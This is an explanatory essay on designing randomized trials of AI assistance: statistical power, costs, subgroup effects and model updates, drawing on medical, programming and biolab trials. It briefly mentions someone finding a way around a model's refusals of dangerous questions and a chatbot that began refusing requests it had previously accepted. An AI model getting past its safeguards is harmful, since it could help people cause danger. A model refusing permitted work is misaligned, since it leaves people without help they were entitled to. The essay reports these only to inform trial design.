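The number of bad outcomes matters more than the number of patients. The Penda trial followed more than 9,000 patients but had only about 100 treatment failures in each group. By chance alone, a count of about 100 has a standard deviation of about 10, and the difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about 14. To be confident that AI had helped, the researchers would have needed roughly 28 fewer failures in the AI group, even before allowing for clustering.

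NPR reported an estimate of 139,000 people from Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors. The paper gives a similar figure, more than 100,000, based on simulations by two researchers who were not among its authors, but it doesn't state how large a benefit they assumed. We can estimate that benefit by working backwards from the trial's original plan, which assumed a 2% failure rate without AI, a clustering factor of 1.5 and the loss of 10% of patients before follow-up ended.

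| Failure rate with AI | Failures prevented per 1,000 patients | People needed in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 10 | 7,700 |
| 1.5% | 5 | 36,000 |
| 1.8% | 2 | 244,000 |

The researchers planned for the first row and set a target of 9,000, which left some margin. Under the same assumptions, 139,000 people would be enough to detect a fall from 2% to about 1.74%, or 2.6 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. This is a reconstruction, and the simulations may have used different assumptions, but the 139,000 depends on what counts as a meaningful benefit. If AI reduced the odds of failure by 23%, as the trial's adjusted estimate suggests, about 44,000 people would be enough.

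Enrolling more patients at the same clinics would not be enough. If the 103 clinical officers in the trial saw all 139,000 patients, each would see about 1,350, and the clustering factor would rise from 1.5 to about 8.6. The trial would provide only as much information as about 16,000 independent patients. It would need many more officers, probably around 1,500 in total. At Penda's enrollment rate, reaching 139,000 patients would take more than three years.

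A trial could also enrol only patients who are likely to have a bad outcome. Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's authors, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care deals with common conditions, including ones that go away by themselves. Leaving out patients with such conditions would make a benefit easier to detect, but the result would not show whether the tool is worth using for all the patients a clinic sees.

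### Where the money goes

Paying participants can be a large expense. If the 246 tasks in METR's first trial took two hours each, the developers' pay at $150 an hour came to about $74,000, or $4,600 per developer. The later trial had more than 800 tasks, which at the same rate and length would have cost about $240,000. That is probably why METR cut the pay to $50 an hour, which would have brought the cost down to about $80,000.

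The most relevant participants are often the most expensive. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Using students made it less clear what the results meant for law firms.

When a trial takes place during ordinary work, the employer is already paying the participants, but the researchers still need staff. At Penda, research assistants screened 17,626 patients to enrol 9,691, and then phoned each enrolled patient twice. If each call took five minutes, the calls would have taken about 1,600 hours, not counting repeat attempts when patients didn't answer.

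Expert grading can take hundreds of hours too. Penda's panel of six physicians reviewed 2,000 sets of notes and 1,000 alerts, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes each. Two of the physicians also judged each possible treatment failure independently, and a third decided if they could not agree.

The AI cost little by comparison. GPT-4o cost 4 cents per patient, or about $190 for everyone in the AI group, and would cost less than $3,000 even in a trial of 139,000 people. Cheaper models alone would therefore hardly reduce the cost of a trial like this one. The 4 cents don't include the cost of building AI Consult into the clinics' record system, and agents that work for hours would cost much more.

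Oversight adds work that doesn't appear in the results. The Penda trial needed approval from an ethics committee, two counties and a national research commission. An independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients, and the researchers had to report serious adverse events within 48 hours of learning about them. They also documented 921 departures from the trial's rules, most caused by ordinary events such as a change of shift.

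Finally, trials take time. PATH, the non-profit that ran the Penda trial, expected results by the end of 2025. Enrolling the patients took only 12 weeks, but the paper did not appear until June 2026. By then GPT-4o was well behind the best models, and Agweyu and colleagues say their results should serve as a benchmark for their time rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do.

If a tool helps patients or workers, a trial also delays the benefit. People in the control group go without the tool until the trial ends, and everyone else may have to wait for the results. If the tool does harm, a trial exposes far fewer people to it than giving it to everyone and finding out later would.

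### Cheaper ways to run a trial

Giving each person more tasks reduces the number of people to recruit, but it also increases the total number of tasks. The best balance depends on what each costs. Suppose it costs $600 to recruit and train a participant and $150 to pay for and grade each task. With a d of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.1, the options are

| Tasks per person | People | Tasks in total | Cost |
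|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 350 | $262,500 |
| 6 | 88 | 528 | $132,000 |
| 20 | 52 | 1,040 | $187,200 |

The cheapest number of tasks per person is

m = √[(cost per person / cost per task) × (1 − r)/r]

which gives 6 here. If people were free to recruit, it would be cheaper to give each of them a single task. A trial with fewer people also gives a less reliable picture of how the effect varies between them.

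Information collected before a trial can also save money if it predicts the outcome well. In METR's trial, the developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. Adjusting for a measure that predictive removes 0.6², or 36%, of the variation in the outcome, so a trial that needed 175 people per group would need only about 112.

#### Using routine records

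Researchers can save much more if the data they need already exist. The British trial EDITH will test two ways of using AI in breast screening against the usual two human readers. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), an entry in a public trial registry, describes a plan to include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. The government is providing £11 million, according to the University of Warwick's *Warwick Professor to lead cutting-edge trial using AI to catch breast cancer*. That is about £17 per woman.

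EDITH costs so little per person because the women are coming for screening anyway. They are included unless they opt out, so staff don't have to ask each woman for consent, and the screening programme and cancer registries will record who later develops cancer. The £17 excludes the cost of screening, which the health service would pay for without a trial.

The EDITH trial randomizes clinic days, and every centre uses all three methods. Randomizing whole centres would have left only about ten centres per method, and the centres differ widely. The researchers consider one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women to be meaningful. If screening normally finds 5 per 1,000, as it did in the Swedish MASAI trial, detecting a rise to 6 would take about 86,000 women per group. EDITH plans for 220,000 per group, to allow for clustering and to study rarer outcomes such as interval cancers.

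The trial will be slow despite its low cost per person. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported in February 2025 that testing would start that April, but the registry entry lists May 2026 as the planned date of first enrolment. Enrolment is due to end in November 2028, and the final analysis requires either a second round of screening or more than three years of follow-up, so it is unlikely before late 2031. The researchers will also store the trial's mammograms and use them to compare several AI systems. This comparison may help keep the results relevant, although it will test the systems' accuracy and not how radiologists work with them.

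Routine records also leave things out. A cancer registry should capture nearly every cancer, but a clinic's records won't show that a patient got worse and went to a different hospital. The Penda researchers made thousands of phone calls to find out whether this had happened.

#### Sharing tasks and planning rollouts

Designing good tasks and scoring rules is slow, and each team often starts from nothing. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested that a group of organizations could build shared libraries of tasks, and one said this would bring "huge economies of scale". If a set of tasks costs $200,000 to develop and ten trials use it, each trial's share is $20,000. Shared tasks would also make results easier to compare, but a flaw in them would affect every trial that used them. If the library became public, the solutions might end up in models' training data.

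A randomized rollout saves on recruitment because the company already employs the people it wants to learn about. Another researcher suggested having AI agents try out a trial before any humans do. The agents could find unclear instructions or unintended shortcuts in the tasks, and these problems are much cheaper to discover before paying 350 people. As with simulated users, the agents' results can't replace those of real participants.

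Some costs recur with each new model. Researchers can rerun a static benchmark in an afternoon, but to test a new model on people they have to recruit again, and they often can't reuse earlier participants because those people have already seen the tasks.

### Can rich description replace statistical power?

An alternative to expensive large trials may be to study a few people closely. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, after running a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. They randomly assigned ten employees with no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024. The three-day task was to get bacteria to produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin.

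| Result | Internet alone | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed all steps within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Test confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

These results are very weak evidence on whether o1 helped. If o1 made no difference, the four first-attempt successes would still split 3 to 1 or more unevenly about half the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −16 to 73 percentage points. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference between the groups.

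Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that seeking statistical power "does not make sense for uplift studies". In their view, people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They also argue that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer, and would learn more from a detailed record of what people do, including which mistakes they make and at which step.

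Close observation taught the researchers things that a success rate would have missed. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this problem, but participants then complained that its long answers slowed them down. These details would be useful to a company improving its product or a team designing a larger trial. The researchers also suggest that developers could hinder misuse by having models refuse to give specific instructions for operating laboratory equipment.

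Variation between people is a reason to run larger trials. With five people per group, one unusually careful volunteer can change the result, and a detailed description of that volunteer won't show what would have happened without AI. Observations about mistakes also need a comparison. If people make four mistakes each with AI and seven without it, looking only at the AI group would miss the improvement.

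A large enough trial may also be more practical than the argument suggests. If the true success rates at the first attempt were 20% and 60%, about 20 people per group would give 80% power. If they were 60% and 80%, the trial would need about 80 per group, or 160 in total. That is a lot of people to supervise in a laboratory for three days, but the earlier study of 153 novices was almost that large. Researchers who dislike yes-or-no tests can report an estimate and its confidence interval instead, though a small trial will still give a very wide interval.

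Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a different way to choose the size of the AI group, based on how likely a would-be attacker is to give up after a failed attempt. If that probability is 1%, they recommend at least 100 people, so that the study can detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. But with 100 people, the chance of seeing at least one such success is only 63%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 people. Even then, a single success wouldn't show that the AI had caused it. Testing 100 novices once each is also a poor way to represent one determined person who tries 100 times and learns from the failures.

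They still propose running one or a few large laboratory trials, perhaps through a consortium, to find out exactly which steps AI helps with, because repeating such trials for every new model would be impractical. Researchers could then turn those steps into a benchmark and test new models on it cheaply. This is sensible as long as someone occasionally checks the benchmark against new human trials. The large trials would still need enough statistical power to distinguish the steps where AI helps from those where a few people in the AI group happened to do well.

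## To whom, and for how long, does a result apply?

A trial can estimate an average effect precisely even when almost nobody in it experienced an effect of that size. Suppose half the participants are novices and half are experts. With AI, the novices' average score rises from 50 to 56 because they learn facts they didn't know. The experts' average falls from 80 to 74 because they sometimes give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. The overall average is 65 with or without AI, so the average effect is zero, even though AI raised the novices' scores and lowered the experts'. Statisticians call this variation "effect heterogeneity".

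In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 640 Kenyan small-business owners to a standard business guide or a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. The trial began in 2023 and measured revenue and profits over the next two months. The researchers had planned in advance to compare owners whose businesses had been doing better or worse than the median. The average effect was near zero, but the stronger group gained, so the average may hide opposite effects.

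| Owners | Effect of the AI adviser, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Weaker half beforehand | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Stronger half beforehand | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |
| Difference between the halves | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 |

The evidence for a difference is fairly good but not overwhelming. The p-value is 0.013, but Otis and colleagues also looked for differences by gender and by earlier use of ChatGPT, and they did not adjust for the number of comparisons. Multiplying the p-value by three, a common and cautious adjustment, gives 0.039.

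The reason for the difference is much less certain. In 2024, Otis and colleagues thought the weaker owners had done worse because they asked for help with harder problems. In the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, they conclude that the two halves asked similar questions and got similar advice, but chose to act on different parts of it. Random assignment supports the estimates in the table but neither explanation.

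### Testing whether two groups differ

To find out whether AI helps novices more than experts, researchers test for an interaction, which here means the difference between the effects on the two groups. This takes far more people than testing the average effect. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains why. If a trial has N people, half of them with AI, and individual scores have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the average effect is

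√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction compares four groups of N/4 people: novices with and without AI, and experts with and without AI. Its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of an interaction, meaning the difference in effect between two equal-sized subgroups, is twice that of the average effect. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so a trial needs four times the sample to detect an interaction as large as the average effect. If the interaction is half as large, the trial needs sixteen times the sample.

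The table applies this to scores with a standard deviation of 20 points. A trial would need about 350 people to have 80% power to detect an average effect of 6 points.

| Effect on novices | Effect on experts | Average effect | Difference | People needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 3 | 5,600 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 1,400 |
| 12 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 350 |
| 6 | −6 | 0 | 12 | 350 |

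When the effects in two groups are exactly opposite, even an enormous trial would find no average effect, but a trial with 350 people would probably detect the difference between the groups. The number of participants needed therefore depends on the shape of an interaction as well as its size. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* sorts interactions by whether an effect reverses, disappears or only weakens in the other group, and recommends sample sizes for each.

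Gelman considers it reasonable to assume by default that an interaction is half the size of the average effect. A trial with 80% power to detect the average effect has only 10% power to detect an interaction that small, and statistically significant estimates of the interaction are, on average, more than three times its true size. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* tells researchers to allow about four times the sample for interactions, which is enough only if they expect the difference between groups to be as large as the average effect. It also tells them to state openly when a trial is too small for subgroup analysis, as most of the trials discussed so far are.

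Finding out whether AI helps one group more than another requires testing the difference between their gains. Researchers often test each group separately instead, and conclude that AI helps only the group with a significant result. Suppose AI raises novices' scores by 6 points and experts' by 4, each with a standard error of 2.5. Only the novices' gain is significant, but the difference between the two gains is 2 points with a standard error of 3.5, so there is no good evidence that AI helps novices more.

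### Did experience predict which radiologists benefited?

Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* describes a study, published in March 2024, that tested whether a hospital could tell from a doctor's experience if AI would help. In the study, 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, sometimes with predictions from CheXpert, an AI image classifier, not a language model. The researchers measured how far each estimate was from the average estimate of five specialists.

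Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 percentage points. AI reduced the error by 1.4 points for the radiologist who gained most and increased it by 1.3 for the one who lost most. These figures already allow for noise. Each radiologist read only a few dozen X-rays in each condition, so some would seem to gain or lose a lot by luck. The researchers therefore moved each estimate towards the average:

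adjusted effect = average + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] × (observed effect − average)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across people, and s is the standard error of one person's estimate. If the average effect is 6 points, τ is 5 and s is 10, someone who seems to gain 26 points has an adjusted estimate of 10 points.

The researchers then tried to use years of experience, specialization in chest radiology, and earlier use of AI tools to predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Together, these three traits did not identify who would gain more. AI reduced the error by 0.07 points among the radiologists predicted to gain more, and by 0.09 among the others. The confidence intervals extend about 0.3 points either way, so experience could still matter a little, but a hospital could not sensibly use it to decide who gets AI.

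The AI's accuracy mattered much more. When CheXpert's prediction was within 20 points of the specialists' estimate, it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, it increased their error by 17. Such large mistakes were rare, though, and may have occurred on unusually difficult X-rays.

#### Regression to the mean

The researchers also tested whether AI helped weaker radiologists more. The result of a simple analysis was probably misleading. It strongly suggested that weaker radiologists benefited more, with each extra point of unassisted error associated with about 0.36 points more benefit.

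Suppose all radiologists are equally good, with a true error of 10 points, and AI has no effect. By chance, some have an error of 12 on the X-rays they read without AI, and others have an error of 8. With AI, both groups average 10, so AI seems to have helped the "weak" radiologists by 2 points and harmed the "strong" ones by 2.

The mistake is to use the same unassisted readings to measure both a radiologist's skill and the benefit of AI. When the researchers measured skill on some X-rays and benefit on others, the relationship between the two was no longer significant. The Kenyan trial did not have this problem because it compared owners who got AI with owners who got a business guide. Owners who had an unusually bad few months beforehand probably recovered somewhat afterwards in both groups, so the recovery cancels out of the comparison.

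### Subgroups chosen after the fact

If AI affects everyone equally and researchers compare 20 unrelated pairs of subgroups, the chance of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A reader who sees only the significant comparison can't tell that there were 19 others. Researchers should therefore choose their subgroups before they see the results, and label any later findings as ideas to test in the next trial.

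TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for differences in AI's effect among the 57 developers in METR's second trial. Overall, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 6%. On tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, the reduction was 12%, compared with 5% on the others. The developers made these predictions before the random assignment, so the assignment can't have influenced the predictions. But TFD chose the one-hour threshold after trying others, partly because higher thresholds gave bigger differences. TFD also reports no confidence intervals.

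TFD also estimated the effect for each developer, and the largest reduction was 25%. Even if AI helped all 57 developers equally, chance would make some estimates larger than others. TFD's method moves individual estimates towards the average, as in the radiology study. This makes the 25% more believable than a raw estimate, though the uncertainty could still be very large.

These results fit METR's suspicion that developers had withheld the tasks where AI would save the most time. TFD therefore also assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped these more, which gave an overall reduction of 20%. TFD deliberately chose high values and doesn't present the result as a best guess.

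### Trained users and people as they are

People also differ in how well they use AI, and they improve with practice. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected a complete beginner to gain little from AI, but thought the same person might do well after six months of learning to use it. Researchers can test people as they are or train them first, and the results may be very different. Suppose the average scores are

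| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 50 | 53 |
| Training | 52 | 62 |

AI adds 3 points for untrained people and 10 for trained ones. A hospital that buys the AI without training anyone should expect a gain of 3 points. One that introduces both the AI and the training should expect 12, because training adds 2 points even without AI. A trial that trains everyone measures only the 10-point effect of AI on trained people.

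All participants in the Pakistani trials of GPT-4o received training, and *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025) registers a trial of GPT-4o in which doctors needed at least 10 hours of it. Such trials show what AI can do for people who have learned to use it, but not what would happen if a health service gave every doctor the same model without that training. People who complete a long course may also be keener than their colleagues, which would make the result even less representative.

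Trained participants may be the better choice for a regulator worried about misuse, because a determined attacker has time to practise. Another researcher told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse how much a model helps people now with how much it will help them a few years after its release, when they are better at using it. A trial of beginners could find that a model gives reassuringly little help now, even if it will give an alarming amount later.

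*Principles and Guidelines* recommends measuring AI literacy, or skill in using AI, before random assignment. In trials with fewer than 500 people, it also recommends randomizing separately within each level of skill, so that one group doesn't end up with most of the experienced users. These precautions take little effort, but the evidence is mixed on whether AI literacy is one of the strongest influences on AI's effects, as the guidelines expect. Earlier use of ChatGPT made no detectable difference in Kenya, nor did earlier use of AI tools among the radiologists. But past use is a crude measure of skill, so a short practical test might predict more.

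### When the model changes

A chatbot may change during a trial, unlike a drug, whose formula stays the same. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that, during the design of a study, a publicly available model began refusing requests it had previously accepted, although its name had not changed. A provider can also alter the safety filters, the hidden instructions that guide the model, or the tools it can use.

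Suppose a model raises scores by 10 points until an update halfway through the trial, and by 4 points afterwards. The trial will find an average effect of about 7 points, which describes neither version. If researchers know the date of the update, they can analyse the two halves separately, but each half has only half the participants. The problem is worse if some people get the update before others, because people in the same group are then using different versions at the same time.

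Ideally, the provider guarantees a fixed version, often called a snapshot, until the trial ends. Researchers can then say exactly what they tested, and others can use the same version to repeat the trial. However, most customers use the version that keeps changing, so a company deciding whether to buy a year's subscription may learn more from a trial that allows updates and records them.

#### Results about replaced models

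Even when a trial uses a fixed version of the AI, its result may be out of date by the time it is published. The table compares three trials from earlier sections.

| Trial | Model and release date | When the trial collected data | Publication | Age of model at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 diagnosis trial | GPT-4, March 2023 | November to December 2023 | October 2024 | 19 months |
| AI Consult in Kenya | GPT-4o, May 2024 | April to July 2025 | June 2026 | 25 months |
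| METR's first trial | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among others, February 2025 | February to June 2025 | July 2025 | 5 months |

Goh and colleagues collected their data in a month, but their paper was published ten months later, after OpenAI had released both GPT-4o and o1-preview. METR published its results within weeks of finishing data collection, but still had to start a new trial the next month because programmers' tools had advanced. Faster publication helps, but designing a trial and recruiting people still take time.

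### Keeping results up to date

Medical researchers use a design called a platform trial to test a series of new treatments. It keeps the same rules, outcomes and staff while treatments enter and leave, and the treatments share a control group. Suppose researchers want to test three AI models with 175 people per group. Three separate trials would need 1,050 people, but a platform trial that tested all three at once would need 700. When a new model comes out, the tasks, graders and ethical approval are already in place.

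Models usually come out at different times, so a platform trial has to keep recruiting people to the control group. Suppose the control group's average rises from 50 to 55 over a year because search engines add AI features. If people with a new model score 62, its benefit is 7 points, but a comparison with last year's control group would show 12. Continuous recruitment reduces the saving from sharing a control group, and returning participants need new tasks of the same difficulty. The trial also needs people who are willing to work without AI, who are increasingly hard to find. Using an older model as the permanent comparison, much as METR's pilot used Opus 4.6, would remove the need for them until the provider withdrew that model.

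Another option is to run many small trials. One small trial is usually too imprecise to be useful, but several in different places can reveal something that a single large trial can't, which is how much the effect varies between settings. If that variation has a standard deviation of τ, and k trials of equal size have N people altogether, the standard error of the average effect across settings is

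√(τ²/k + 4/N)

with effects measured in standard deviations of individual scores. If τ is 0.2, one trial of 2,000 people gives a standard error of about 0.20. Ten trials of 200 people in different settings give 0.08, with no more participants. This works only if researchers publish all ten results, including the disappointing ones, and measure similar outcomes. *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to report the mean, standard deviation and number of people in every group, which makes it possible to combine their trials later.

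The cheapest approach would be to calibrate a benchmark against past trials. Researchers would compare several models' benchmark scores with how much each model helped people, then predict a new model's benefit from its score alone. In the illustrative joint-accuracy example, every 10-point rise in the model's accuracy raises the user's accuracy by 2.25 points, as long as the rates at which users accept good and bad advice don't change. The prediction would fail if a new model gave more convincing explanations or prompted users for missing details. An ordinary exam may not work as the benchmark, since models' medical exam scores in the trial by Bean and colleagues were largely unrelated to how well people did with each model.

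A calibrated benchmark seems useful for deciding which models need a human trial soonest. It should not replace the trials, because only new human data can show that the calibration has stopped working. Three or four past models are also too few to calibrate it well, particularly for a new model that scores higher than all of them.

### What researchers should report

Readers can judge whether a result applies to them only if they know what the researchers tested. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that AI companies' reports on new models often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did an intensive planning exercise.

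Medicine has had reporting standards for decades, including CONSORT, a widely used checklist for randomized trials. Its extension CONSORT-AI (2020) added 14 items for trials of AI. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, these cover the algorithm's version, the source of its training data, the policy on updates, and how people and the AI interacted during the trial. A companion standard, SPIRIT-AI, covers the plan researchers write before the trial. Both AI standards assume a medical setting and a system that stays the same, so they fit a trial of a mammogram reader better than one of a chatbot that changes every few weeks.

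In a separate proposal, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask AI companies to report the exact model version they tested, which safeguards were active, and how they got the model to perform at its best. The safeguards matter because a model that refuses dangerous questions in a test may answer them after someone finds a way around its refusals. But the main criteria are for benchmarks about chemical and biological risks, and the only advice on human trials is preliminary and appears in an appendix.

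*Principles and Guidelines* tries to fill this gap with 33 guidelines for trials of AI assistance. Several of them concern how far a result applies. Researchers should

- define the participants by their expertise and AI literacy
- name the AI tool and the comparison in the title
- choose subgroups in advance and test for interactions
- state where readers should not apply the result
- report harms such as loss of skill, even when they are not significant
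- disclose support from AI companies, including free access to models.

The guidelines also include a template for stating a result. With it, the result of the trial by Otis and colleagues would read something like "Among 640 Kenyan small-business owners recruited through Facebook, access to a GPT-4 adviser changed an index of revenue and profits by 0.05 standard deviations (−0.06 to 0.16) over two months, compared with a business guide." To fit the template, a claim such as "AI doesn't help small businesses" would need the details that limit it.

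*Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following its guidelines improves research, and says that experts should review and pilot them before anyone uses them to design studies or inform policy. It also argues against adopting only some of them, because a strength in one area can't make up for a weakness in another. That is a good reason not to call a trial rigorous if it follows only some of the guidelines, but a small team that can't follow all 33 should still report the model version and the number of people it excluded.

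### Generalizing from one trial

If the people in a trial differ from those a decision-maker cares about, it may be possible to adjust for this. In the example at the start of this section, AI added 6 points for novices and subtracted 6 for experts. At a firm where 80% of staff are novices, the expected effect would be

0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−6) = 3.6 points

But if the trial had 350 people and a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −1 to 8. The calculation also assumes that the firm's novices, tasks and AI are like those in the trial, and no statistical formula can guarantee that they are.

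*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates how much results might vary from one trial to another. It treats the result of METR's first trial as the sum of an average effect across many possible trials, a part specific to that trial, and random error. A single trial can't show how large the specific part is, so the paper takes its typical size from databases of medical and economic trials. Based on the medical trials, another trial of the same generation of tools could have found that AI halved the time per task or multiplied it by 2.4. The estimated probability that AI slowed programmers down on average is between 66% and 79%, depending on the assumptions.

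More developers in the original trial would hardly have helped predict the result of another trial. The author puts the average variation between trials in the medical database at 0.22, on the logarithmic scale that METR used. Even without random error, the difference between two trials' results would have a standard deviation of √2 × 0.22, or 0.31. In about a third of such pairs, the ratio of times with and without AI would be at least 36% higher in one trial than in the other. These numbers are rough, since nobody knows whether trials of AI vary as much as trials of medicines, and a close repeat with similar developers and tasks should vary less. But they show why METR's narrower interval, from 2% to 39% more time, applies to its own developers and tasks and not to programming in general.

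A developer of an AI system can reasonably claim that the version tested in a trial helped the participants do a particular task. Extending the claim to a new version is safer if the interface, the users and the way they work stay the same, and if a benchmark or a small trial shows no loss of performance. The developer would need a new trial to extend the claim to another profession.

For a regulator assessing dangerous uses, a positive result generalizes better than a negative one. If a trial shows that a model helps novices carry out a dangerous task, later models can probably do so too unless their safeguards are stronger. If a trial finds no benefit, the model might still help with a different route to the same harm, as one researcher warned Paskov and colleagues. It might also help more skilled people, or the same people after more practice. A regulator who allows a release partly because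 a trial found no benefit should decide in advance what would require a new trial, such as better tools for using the model, weaker safeguards, or evidence that users have become much more skilled.
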